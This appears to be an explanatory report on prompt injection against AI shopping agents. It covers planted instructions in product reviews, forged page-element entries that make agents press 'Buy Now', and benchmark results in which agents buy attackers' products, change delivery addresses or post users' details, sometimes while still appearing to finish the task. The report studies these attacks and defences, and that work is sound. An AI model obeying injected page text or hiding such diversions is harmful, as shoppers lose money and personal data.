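# Prompt injection against AI shopping agents across model tiers

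## What is a shopping agent, and what is prompt injection?

A shopping agent is a language-model system that uses a browser or software tools to search for, compare, order or pay for products on a user's behalf. To do this, it has to read text that other people wrote, including product listings, customer reviews, messages from sellers and websites. Prompt injection is an attack in which text that the model should treat as data changes the model's behaviour as if the text came from someone with authority. On a shop page, such text can lead an agent to order something its user didn't want.

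The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people building software on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, noticed that text fed into a program could override the program's instructions. The early cases mostly involved a user typing into a chatbot. Once models could browse the web, the text could come from a page the user had never seen. Agents with access to a payment card have since given the people who write such pages a financial motive.

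### One purchase, step by step

An agent has two parts. The backbone model is the language model that makes the decisions, and the agent framework is the software that shows it pages, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The model takes in text, and often screenshots, and produces text. When its output names an action, such as opening a link or pressing a button, the framework performs the action and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then runs again, and this loop repeats many times during a purchase.

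In Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*, Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, describes buying a USB-C charger this way. Gemini compared chargers, asked him about wattage and colour, found a $10 discount code and helped him check out. An agent using an ordinary browser would handle a similar order roughly as follows.

1. The user asks for a USB-C charger of at least 65 watts for under $40. The model reads this sentence together with standing instructions from the agent's developer, which describe the available tools and the rules for using them, and it writes a search query.
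2. The framework runs the search and returns a page of titles, prices, star ratings and short descriptions. Sellers wrote most of it. The model picks a few results to open.
3. On each product page the model reads the description, the specifications and the customer reviews. It checks the wattage and the price against the request, then either returns to the results or puts the charger in the basket.
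4. The basket page lists the item, the quantity and the delivery options, often with offers of extras. The model checks the contents and moves on to the checkout.
5. At the payment page the framework supplies an address and a means of payment, or stops and asks the user. With ChatGPT Wallet, a payment function that OpenAI launched in November 2026, the user reviews the items, the total and the card and approves with a face or fingerprint check. The payment network then issues a substitute card number, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026).

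Much of this can happen while the user is doing something else. Agents can track a price over time and look for the right moment to buy (The Business Times, *Who picked this gift?*, 2026), and Muse, Meta's personal agent, keeps comparing products after the user has closed the app. By the time the agent reaches the checkout, the model may have read thousands of words from sellers and reviewers, but only a sentence or two from the user.

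### Instructions and data in one sequence

The model receives all of this text as a single sequence: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the product pages and the model's own earlier output. Frameworks put markers around the parts, and developers train models to give a user's request more weight than a web page. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that can fail. No separate mechanism forces the model to treat page text as data only.

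Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Engineers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have an equally complete fix.

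Prompt injection is harder to defend against in shopping because page text should influence what the agent buys. If a review says that a charger overheats, the agent has a good reason to choose another, but a sentence in the same review telling AI systems to buy a particular brand is an attack. Ignoring all reviews would protect the agent from attacks like this but leave it of little use to shoppers.

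Direct prompt injection arrives through the channel where the user normally types. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text or an image, called the payload, in outside content that the agent reads, such as a review or a listing. Shoppers rarely have a reason to attack their own agents, so direct injection matters here mainly as a comparison in tests. Its success rates do not carry over to shop pages, because a model that obeys a hostile sentence in the user's channel is doing something close to following the user, as its developer trained it to do, while a reviewer has no authority over the order.

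### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents also buy the wrong thing when nobody is attacking them. In autumn 2026 the card network Visa instructed 22 personal agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, using pages on which nobody had planted anything. Each agent was assigned 15 shopping trips. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or even a suitable suggestion. If every agent completed its 15 trips, about 140 of the 330 trips failed. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming.

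CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes an ordinary mistake by an agent and a hypothetical attack on one. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco technology start-up, told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it secured one for $30,000, which he could not afford. The founder of the company that makes the agent told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. In the hypothetical attack, an agent with a user's credit card lands on a fraudulent page with an instruction in large letters to paste in the card number. If the agent complies, the attack is an indirect prompt injection, because a third party wrote the instruction.

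Developers make the same distinction. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) writes that any agent of this kind will make mistakes and will sometimes be attacked through the data it reads, and that Meta designed the surrounding software on the assumption that an attack may be under way. Meta also offers outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

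When measuring attacks, researchers can mistake an agent's ordinary errors for successful injections. Suppose an agent buys a certain charger in 10 out of 100 runs when the page is clean, and in 30 out of 100 when the page carries a payload. The payload then accounts for about 20 of the 30 purchases. Without the clean runs, a tester would attribute all 30 to the payload.

### What the attacker can do

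A prompt injection attacker can write a review, a listing, a message or a website, but cannot tamper with the agent's backbone model or framework, the developer's instructions or the user's request. Stolen passwords and compromised browser extensions are also real dangers, but they are different attacks and need different defences.

Even within these limits, attackers differ in how much they control. A reviewer can write a few lines on a page that someone else owns, and the shop may delete them. A seller controls the whole text of a listing, including the parts that appear in search results. Someone who runs a fake shop controls all of its text and buttons, but must first get the agent to visit. None of them needs to break into anything, since shops invite strangers to write on their pages. Some published attacks assume more access, such as to the model's internal parameters, so their success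 rates apply to a stronger attacker than a dishonest seller.

### Attack success rate

Attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. The difficulty is deciding what counts as an attempt. Suppose a tester builds 20 scenarios, each a shopping task with one payload on one page. Models vary from run to run, so the tester runs each scenario five times, for 100 runs in total. The attack works in all five runs of one scenario, three runs of another, and one run each of four more. It never works in the other 14 scenarios, so the total is 12 successes.

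| What the tester counts | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| Scenarios in which most runs succeeded | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Attempts, only within scenarios broken at least once | 12 of 30 | 40% |

All four rates come from the same runs, and each is useful for a different purpose. The 12% rate estimates the risk on a single shopping trip where the agent encounters a payload. The 30% rate matters to an attacker who can wait, because thousands of agents may see a listing and one success in a given setting may be enough. The 40% rate measures how reliably a payload works in scenarios where it has succeeded at least once. It is the easiest to misread because it excludes every scenario in which the agent resisted every time.

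The rate of scenarios broken at least once also depends on the number of runs, since more runs can raise it but never lower it. If every run had an independent 12% chance of success, five runs would break 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%, of the scenarios. The rate in the example is only 30% because the successes cluster in a few vulnerable scenarios. A reader cannot convert one kind of rate into another without the results of the individual runs.

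Some runs don't test the attack because the agent fails to open the page with the payload. If that happens in 20 of 100 runs and the attack succeeds in 12 of the other 80, the success rate among agents that met the payload is 15%. Counting all 100 runs lowers the rate to 12% and makes the agent look more resistant than it is. Studies also define success differently. The agent might recommend the attacker's product, put it in the basket or pay for it, and only paying for it costs the user money.

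### Model tier

A model tier is a language model's place in its developer's range, ranked by capability and price. Anthropic's tiers, for example, are Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in ascending order.

Capability is how well the model performs on tasks, usually measured by benchmarks. Price is what the developer charges for a given amount of text, and the developer can change it without altering the model. Release date matters separately, because a newer model may have been trained against attacks first described after its predecessor came out, and a new small model can outperform an old large one. Reasoning effort is a setting that determines how much text the model generates before it acts. The same model can run at low or high effort, and running it to make a purchase costs more at high effort because it produces more text.

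Haiku and Opus models from the same generation differ in capability and price but have roughly the same release date. An Opus model and its successor share a tier, but their release dates differ, and usually their capability does too. Running one model at two effort settings comes closest to isolating a single factor. Last year's cheap model and this year's expensive one differ in nearly every way, so any difference in their test results could have several causes.

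Shoppers often can't choose which model their agent uses. Google, for example, runs its free agent on Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Most published attack tests used models from 2025, such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5.

### Which agents can pay at the end of 2026

Most shopping agents ask before they pay, though some let the user give permission in advance. ChatGPT Wallet is among the stricter ones, requiring a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). At launch, the wallet works only through "dots", OpenAI's personal agents, and only for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to let the agent buy more independently within set spending limits, product categories and time windows.

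Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026 and in Britain in November. Meta says the shopper must approve each purchase, even after connecting the shop and saving a payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026).

Google allows its agent to do more. Clubic's *L'agent IA de Gemini peut désormais appeler le garagiste* reports that Google began rolling out its Gemini agent free of charge in six countries on 17 November, with payment through Google Pay in the United States. Google designed the agent to get the user's confirmation or pre-approval before it presses "Buy", and lets the user set a firm spending cap. To pre-approve a purchase, the user names the item, a maximum price and the shops where Gemini may look, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google Wallet, con Agents segui gli acquisti fatti da Gemini*. On some websites, the agent still hands the screen back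 to the user for the final click.

Retailers differ in which shopping agents they allow. Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, can watch a price and complete the purchase when it reaches a level the customer has set, according to CBS News. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) notes that Amazon has also blocked Muse from its shop. Walmart, by contrast, announced profiles in October through which customers can authorise outside agents. By default, customers approve each purchase, but they can instead set a spending limit of, for example, $50, $100 or $200.

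Actual use is still small. Wahba cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain finding that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Shoppers are also wary of full delegation. In a survey by the identity-management company Okta, reported by Digiday, 31% said they would be likely to let an agent complete a purchase they had not reviewed, and 67% said they would be unlikely to. Pre-approval can remove that review, because the user sets the conditions and the agent may then choose and pay for a product before anyone has looked at the page that influenced its choice.

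## How does text on a shop page lead to a purchase the user did not want?

Text on a shop page can lead to an unwanted purchase in three ways. It can contain an instruction that the agent follows, it can forge the data the agent uses to operate the page, or it can describe a product so persuasively that the agent picks it without being told to. Each calls for a different defence. A model that almost never obeys planted instructions may still press the wrong button half the time when someone has forged the page data.

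### Planted orders

The attacker puts an instruction addressed to AI systems where an agent will read it, such as in a product review. The instruction might be to buy a particular brand, raise the quantity or open another website. If the model follows it, the framework carries out the action as usual, because a command to press a button looks the same whether the user's request or the review led to it.

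*ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on web agents, puts injected text in four places. The text can sit in ordinary page content, such as a community post or support message, and imitate the style of the page around it. It can appear in a pop-up that covers the page, though an attacker normally needs control of the site to add one. It can also appear in a notice beside the normal content, which typically says that the page is out of date and that the agent must take an extra step to fix it. Finally, it can occupy an advertising slot, such as a promoted product card.

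Today's agents read the whole page in one call to the model, as *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out, so injected text anywhere on the page can lead the agent to click any element. A reviewer can't press "Buy" in someone else's account, but text in a review can lead the shopper's agent to press it. The same paper separates outbound attacks, where the injected text directs the agent to act on some other element, from inbound attacks, where it directs the agent to act on the attacker's own element, such as by typing another party's data into a field. For a shopper, an outbound attack could cause an unwanted order, and an inbound attack could leak an address or card number.

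### One planted order from review to payment

Suppose a user asks an agent for a USB-C charger of at least 65 watts and lets it spend up to $40 without asking again. A popular charger at $24 meets the request. A rival seller, whose charger costs $39 and delivers only 45 watts, posts a review on the popular charger's page. The review starts as a complaint about slow delivery and then instructs AI shopping assistants to order the rival's charger instead. The rival makes the sale only if all of the following happen.

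1. The review gets onto the page and stays there. The shop may screen reviews for text addressed to AI systems, or delete this one after a complaint.
2. The agent opens the popular charger's page, and the framework includes the review in what it shows the model. If the agent chooses straight from the search results, or the review sits on the fourth page of several hundred, the model never receives it.
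3. The model treats the sentence as an instruction. A model that recognises the attempt may ignore it or warn the user.
4. The agent finds the rival's charger and puts it in the basket. The charger may be out of stock, or the model may read the listing, notice the 45 watts and go back to the $24 one.
5. The order passes any checks outside the model. The $40 cap does nothing against a $39 charger. A payment mandate, the signed record of a user's authorisation used in the Agent Payments Protocol, could block the order if it named the product or the wattage.
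6. The user doesn't intervene. In this case the user gave permission in advance and sees no approval screen. An approval screen might not have helped much, because a user who never saw the $24 charger has little reason to object to one at $39.

Even after payment, the user may notice the wrong wattage and send the charger back.

Invented numbers can illustrate how these conditions combine. Suppose that while the review is up, 40% of agents on this errand read it, 10% of those obey it, 60% of those get the rival's charger into the basket, and half of those orders get past the checks and the user. Then 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.012, or 12 unwanted purchases per 1,000 shopping trips. A laboratory test that puts the payload directly in front of the model, and counts a success as soon as the model obeys, would give a success rate of 10% for the same agent. But 12 in 1,000 could still suit the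 rival very well, since the review takes almost no effort to write.

### Forged page data

An instruction planted on a shop page works only if the model obeys someone other than the user. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a different attack, agent data injection, which makes an agent press "Buy Now" while it is still doing what the user asked. The attacker writes text that the model mistakes for data from a trusted source, such as the framework's own description of the page.

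The attack exploits how web agents operate a page. A page's raw code is long and cluttered, so the agent's framework turns it into a compact list. Each button, link and piece of visible text gets an entry with a label and an identifier, usually a number. The framework keeps a private table that links each identifier to the real element. To click an element, the model outputs its identifier, and the framework looks up the element and clicks it.

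Suppose the user asks for a summary of a product's reviews. One review contains a line that imitates the framework's entry for a button. The label suggests that the button will show more of the review, but the number is that of the page's real "Buy Now" button. The model mistakes the line for a genuine entry and outputs the number to read on. The framework looks up the number in its table, which the attacker hasn't altered, and presses "Buy Now". The attacker can work out the number in advance because these frameworks number elements in the order they appear.

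On a shop with one-click ordering, that press may complete a purchase. On other shops it opens a checkout, and the agent has to complete several more steps, during which the model might detect that something has gone wrong.

Choi and colleagues made the click attack work against Claude in Chrome (Anthropic's browser agent), Antigravity (a Google coding agent that can also browse) and Nanobrowser (an open-source browser agent). Antigravity also identified elements by their screen coordinates, which the researchers could forge too. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm the click but didn't name the element or give a reason, so the request would not have seemed odd to a user who had asked for a summary of reviews. The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which gives each element a random identifier that an attacker can't predict.

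These demonstrations showed that the attack is possible but did not measure its success rate on any of the three products. The researchers measured success rates in a separate test. They gave six models structured data with a forged entry, asked a question about the data and counted how often the answer contained the attacker's version. Some of the data imitated Nanobrowser's page lists, and the rest was in JSON, a format software tools commonly use to return records such as emails and calendar events.

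| Model | Web-page data | JSON data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 100.0% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5-mini (August 2025) | 100.0% | 40.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 33.3% | 34.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 60.0% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 93.3% | 43.3% |

On web-page data, the lower-tier Claude and Gemini models did worse than the higher-tier ones, while both OpenAI models failed every time. The exact gaps are uncertain because every web-page rate is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests a small set of cases. The difference between Opus and Sonnet could be only four cases out of 15. The JSON rates are much closer together and vary little by tier.

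A forged web-page entry can fool a language model even if its punctuation only resembles the real format. In SQL injection, by contrast, the attacker must reproduce the database's punctuation exactly, because a program with strict rules reads it. When the researchers used the wrong kind of bracket in forged entries, GPT-5.2 still accepted between 20% and 53% of them. A shop therefore can't solve the problem by filtering out one or two special characters. The researchers tried stripping a wide range of punctuation from untrusted text, but this also damaged web links and file paths, so the models got many ordinary questions wrong.

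### Why filters for planted orders miss forged data

Most defences against prompt injection try to keep instructions apart from data. Developers train models to ignore instructions in web pages, and some add a second model that scans incoming text for phrases typical of an attack. These defences can miss a forged button because it contains no instruction. It consists of a label and a number, like hundreds of genuine entries on the same page, and the model uses the page by acting on such entries.

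Choi and colleagues compared planted instructions with forged data using an extended version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking, travel and office tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.2 with no added defences followed planted instructions in 0.2% of 935 attacks, while forged data succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that scans incoming text, flagged 326 of the 935 planted instructions and none of the 108 forgeries.

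Checking the agent's actions against the user's request helped little. If the user wanted reviews and the agent clicks what appears to be a button for more reviews, the action matches the request. AlignmentCheck, which uses a second model for this check, approved 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a human. In 13 of those 14, its reason was unrelated to the forgery.

The defences that worked changed the software around the model. In the web-page test, random identifiers like those in Atlas cut the attack success rate to zero, but the rate rose to between 60% and 100% when the attacker guessed the identifier. The identifiers did not make the models better at spotting forgeries, so they protect only while they stay secret. In the agent test, the strictest setting of CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, stopped every forgery but cut the share of ordinary tasks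 the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. None of these tasks took place in a shop, so the figures may differ for shopping agents.

The attacker needs to know the format the framework uses to present its data. Anyone can find it by inspecting the software if the agent is open-source or runs on the user's computer. Some formats exist only on the developer's servers, but Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that his team had extracted such formats from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. He added that a company's smaller and larger models tend to share a format. An attacker could learn it from a cheap model that is easily manipulated and use it against an expensive one. Choi also said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack was valid, but that his team had not heard of any released or planned fix.

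### Listings that win the choice without an order

A seller can also influence an agent by writing a better listing. *E-GEO* (2025), a testbed for this practice, calls it generative engine optimisation and defines it as rewriting a product description to improve its ranking. David Khandrius, an e-commerce consultant, told The Information that he used to fill a pushchair's title with search terms, but since Amazon added AI to its search, he has written a short title and a description in conversational phrases about trips to the beach and the park. The Amazon executive in charge of Rufus said that brands didn't need to do anything different beyond keeping their product facts up to date, but Modern Retail (2025) found that sellers were adjusting their listings anyway.

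In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a simulated shop where an agent sees a page of eight products and picks one. They shuffled the products' positions between runs and randomly varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags. Because the changes were random, the researchers could attribute differences in how often the agent picked a product to those changes.

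They summarised the results with a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying choices. Each product *j* gets a score *U*, which adds up the weighted effects of its price, rating, position and so on, and the probability that the agent picks it is

P(*j*) = e^*U*(*j*) / Σ e^*U*(*k*),

where the sum runs over all the products on the page. For Claude Sonnet 4, a model of 2025, an "Overall Pick" tag from the shop added 1.06 to a product's score. A product with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9. The tag multiplies those odds by e^1.06, or about 2.9, which brings the chance to 24.3%. The table gives the new chance for the same product after three different changes.

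| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop adds an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Shop adds a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

All three models responded in the same direction, but by very different amounts. The effect of position on the page varied even more between models. Moving a product from the second row to the first helped it about as much as halving its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash the move offset a price rise of only about 17%. Sellers can't simply give themselves the shop's tag or a better position, but they can rewrite their product descriptions.

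The description experiment first measured how often the agent picked each product over 200 runs. The researchers then chose one product at random and gave a second model a screenshot, the product's features and its competitors' market shares. They asked this model to make the description more appealing to the shopping agent without inventing features. In another 200 runs with the new description, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

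The effect varied widely around these averages. The rewrite made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product category and model, but it made a difference of 21.8 points for a mouse pad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model that rewrote the descriptions had one attempt at each, so a seller who kept testing new versions might do better. But the simulated agent could not scroll, read reviews or go back to compare two products, and a real agent that does so may depend less on the description. Besbes and colleagues also ran the simulator with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and still report that rewritten descriptions can raise market share significantly and that the effect of position differs between models.

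Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, directly measured how much a shopper might overpay, which a gain in market share doesn't show. They showed a model two products with the same specifications, rating and price, and added one sentence to the description of one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. The smallest increase at which this happened is the sentence's price-equivalent. They alternated which product came first and which carried the sentence, because models tend to favour the first option they see.

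A sentence describing a pair of headphones as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers influenced GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as much as a price difference of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair. A recommendation by audio experts was equivalent to a price difference of 19.8%. A claim that only a few were left was equivalent to just 1.6%, although GPT-4o chose the product with that claim 95% of the time when prices were equal. A test that only counts choices at equal prices would therefore make the scarcity claim look very powerful, even though a small price difference cancelled it.

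The best-seller sentence offset a price premium of 10.4% for GPT-4o mini, 9.8% for Claude Haiku and 1.8% for Claude Sonnet. A model that is less sensitive to price will accept a larger premium for the same sentence, so these figures don't prove that the claim influenced Sonnet less. Given two identical products, one priced 10% higher, Haiku chose the more expensive one 18% of the time and Sonnet 1%.

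Pictures can also influence a choice. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work in which edited product images changed what models chose, and the benchmark StakeBench includes an image experiment.

### Where sales optimisation ends and attack begins

Buecheler and colleagues distinguish advertising from deception by whether the claim is true. Every sentence in their experiment was plausible, and they stipulated that it was true of the product. On this view, a seller who claims 10,000 customers is advertising if the figure is real and deceiving the agent and its user if it is invented. This distinction works well for factual claims, although an agent usually can't check a sales figure. It doesn't cover planted instructions to buy a product, because an instruction is neither true nor false, and even a listing that is accurate in every detail could contain one.

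Harm to the user is an even less reliable test of whether text is an attack, because true statements can also cost the user money. Under that test, much of ordinary advertising would count as an attack. GPT-4o preferred headphones described as kept by nine out of ten buyers to headphones described as returned by one in ten, which is the same fact, even when the first pair cost up to 22.3% more. On a $130 pair, the wording alone could cost the user about $29, without the page lying, giving the agent an instruction or hiding anything.

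Hidden text is a useful warning sign, since honest sellers seldom need to write text that only machines can see. But some website owners address text to AI systems to ask for an accurate summary, and a planted instruction can also appear visibly in a customer review.

The definition of prompt injection gives a clearer boundary because it depends on the role the text plays. A product description is supposed to influence the choice, so a persuasive one is still data, even if the model gives it too much weight. An order to the agent is written as if it had the user's authority, and a forged button is presented as if it had the framework's. A shop could ban both without judging the merits of any product. An invented customer count is not prompt injection under this definition, but it is still fraud, and it can fool people as well as agents.

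Persuasion that stays within the rules can still make shopping worse for everyone. Earlier research cited by Buecheler and colleagues found that specially written pages could make commercial AI search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competing ones. Each seller has a reason to write such pages, but as more sellers do, the assistants recommend all the products less often.

### What people have found outside laboratories

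In April 2026, Google published a study of prompt injections on the public web. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion pages, for phrases typical of known injections. Most of the matches were harmless, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection, so the researchers used Gemini to classify the purpose of each suspicious passage and then checked the results by hand.

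Many of the real payloads were pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone. Some were requests to include useful context in summaries. Others were meant to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. The payloads closest to shopping were instructions to promote one business over others, and at least one of these appeared to come from an automated search-optimisation tool. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete files on a user's computer. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and few used the more advanced methods researchers had already published.

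Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose by 32%. Google gave no underlying counts, so the figure could describe a few dozen pages or many thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media, pages that require a login and sites that opt out of crawling. The search began with known phrases, so it would probably have missed a forged button, which contains none of them.

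The security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of injections on live websites in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Another security company, Zscaler, has found sites with payloads aimed at payments.

These findings show that people are planting text for agents to read, but not that any shopper has lost money. Google's search covered only pages, so it could not show whether an agent had read a payload, obeyed it or bought anything. When The Hacker News reported in July 2026 on the attack that uses forged page data, nobody had publicly reported its use outside the researchers' demonstrations.

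Losses would be hard to confirm even if they were happening. The user in the charger example would receive a real charger and a valid receipt, and would probably conclude that the agent had chosen badly. Agents often do so without any attack. To tell an attack from a mistake, an investigator would need a record of what the agent read before it paid, including a review that the shop may have since deleted.

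## How do the task and the agent's design change the chance that an attack succeeds?

In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked four shopping agents in a working test shop and recorded each run from the first search to the final order. Planted reviews succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent. Success rates varied much more between tasks. Agents running on GPT-5 bought the attacker's product in about nine out of ten runs, but never followed a review's instructions to post the user's personal details.

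### A test shop under attack

The StakeBench benchmark runs on OneStopMarket, an imitation online shop with search, reviews, a basket, a checkout and order records. The attacker can do only what an ordinary reviewer or seller can, including choosing a review's star rating.

The benchmark has 22 attack templates. Thirteen are indirect and plant a payload in product reviews, while the other nine are direct and serve as a comparison. Some indirect templates steer the agent to a rival product, and others make it change the delivery address, order several times, cancel the purchase or post the user's details publicly. The researchers combined each template with 12 product categories to make 264 cases. They ran each case three times on each of four agents, for 3,168 attacked runs.

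The four agents pair each of two frameworks, Nanobrowser and BrowserUse, with each of two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nanobrowser splits the work between a planning module and a navigation module, while BrowserUse does everything in a single loop. Gemini 2.5 Flash belongs to a cheaper tier of Google's range.

Two features of the set-up favour the attacker. In many of the requests, the user tells the agent to check recent reviews before buying, and those reviews contain the payload. The user also authorises payment in advance and then takes no further part, much as with the pre-approved purchases that Google's agent allows. But the scoring is strict. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the harmful action, so it doesn't count if the agent says it has cancelled an order but hasn't.

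### The same models in two frameworks

In the table, the first three columns of figures show the results of the 468 indirect attacks on each agent, and the last shows the results of the 324 direct attacks. "Erratic behaviour" includes going round in loops, navigating aimlessly and claiming that an existing product did not exist.

| Agent | Indirect ASR | User's task disrupted | Erratic behaviour | Direct ASR |
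|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanobrowser, GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% | 3.85% | 79.01% |
| Nanobrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% | 9.83% | 85.80% |
| BrowserUse, GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% | 4.91% | 92.28% |
| BrowserUse, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% | 28.85% | 76.85% |

In Nanobrowser, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the indirect ASR by 26.92 percentage points, or 126 more successful attacks out of 468. In BrowserUse, the same replacement raised it by only 0.86 points, or four more attacks. How much safer GPT-5 appears than Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore depends on which agent is used to test them.

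The gap in BrowserUse is tiny because large differences in opposite directions mostly cancel out. The next table breaks down some of the indirect attacks by the goal of the planted review. The first row averages two templates, and each other row covers one template with 36 runs per agent.

| Attacker's goal | Nanobrowser, GPT-5 | Nanobrowser, Gemini | BrowserUse, GPT-5 | BrowserUse, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
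| Agent buys the attacker's product | 86.1% | 69.4% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| Agent posts personal details in public | 0.0% | 44.4% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Agent changes the delivery address (first review) | 0.0% | 83.3% | 2.8% | 83.3% |
| Agent changes the delivery address (second review) | 16.7% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 86.1% |

GPT-5 leaked none of the user's details in these runs, but it was more likely than Gemini to buy the wrong product in both frameworks. A shopper who mainly fears a bad purchase would therefore rank the two models differently from one who fears a leaked address, and the overall attack success rate is a poor guide for either shopper.

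The two address reviews tell different stories, which made a large difference to GPT-5's results in BrowserUse and a modest one in Nanobrowser. In BrowserUse, the second review succeeded in 32 of 36 runs and the first in one. In Nanobrowser, the second succeeded in only six. The frameworks differ in their standing instructions, how they present pages and how they plan. The experiment did not vary these parts separately, so a developer can't learn from it which part to change. Wang and colleagues conclude that testers should measure the complete agent instead of the backbone model alone.

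### Attacks that leave the errand finished

Wang and colleagues labelled each indirect injection run for whether the attack succeeded and whether it spoiled the user's task, since either can happen without the other. They named the four possible outcomes.

| | User's task finished | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack failed** | Robust behaviour | Misaligned disruption |
| **Attack succeeded** | Stealthy parasitism | Compounded failure |

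Stealthy parasitism is the hardest outcome for a shopper to notice. An agent might buy the right product but also post the buyer's address in a public review. Or the user might allow a substitute if the reviews recommend one, and the agent buys the one the attacker recommended. In both cases, an order confirmation arrives as expected. The benchmark can count a task as finished even when the parcel is diverted. BrowserUse with GPT-5 changed the delivery address in 32 of 36 runs, and the benchmark recorded no disruption in any of them, presumably because the purchase itself went through.

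The published rates for each template set a minimum for how often an attack succeeded without disrupting the task. If an attack in a review succeeds in 86% of runs and the task is disrupted in 6%, the attack must have succeeded without disruption in at least 80%. Adding these minimums across all 13 indirect templates, the agent still finished the task in at least 84% of the successful attacks on BrowserUse with GPT-5. For BrowserUse with Gemini, the minimum is 49%. A developer who checks only whether the agent finished the task would miss all of these attacks.

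Other attacks are much more visible. One review was written to make the agent post false safety warnings about a product. Depending on the agent, the attack succeeded in 6% to 61% of runs but disrupted the task in 81% to 89%.

The ASR can also miss real harm. In one attack, a review contained instructions to place three separate orders for the same item, and only exactly three counted as a success. Two orders, or a single order for three units, counted as a disruption. With BrowserUse and Gemini, this attack had an ASR of 41.67% but disrupted 88.89% of runs. Some of the difference may come from surplus orders that a real user would have to pay for or return.

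To allow for ordinary mistakes, the researchers reran 60 of the cases on clean pages. Disruption was 16 to 27 percentage points higher under attack, depending on the agent. This comparison doesn't measure how often an agent would have bought the attacker's product anyway. Such purchases were probably rare, since only the planted review recommends that product in the template whose scoring rules the paper prints.

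### Payloads that fit the errand

Wang and colleagues varied how closely the attacker's goal resembled the user's in one of the product-switching attacks. In the first version, the attacker's product was in the category the user wanted. In the second, it was in another category, and in the third, the review asked for something other than a purchase.

| Attacker's goal | ASR, BrowserUse | ASR, Nanobrowser | Task disrupted, BrowserUse | Task disrupted, Nanobrowser |
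|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar product | 70.83% | 79.17% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Product from another category | 30.56% | 27.78% | 9.72% | 12.50% |
| Different kind of action | 5.56% | 27.78% | 27.78% | 48.61% |

Attacks succeed most often when they promote the same kind of product the user asked for. An agent sent to buy a charger can obey a review that recommends another charger and still do roughly what the user asked, whereas obeying a review that recommends a garden chair means abandoning the request. A dishonest seller usually wants the agent to switch to a competing product of the same kind, so this type of attack also has the clearest commercial motive.

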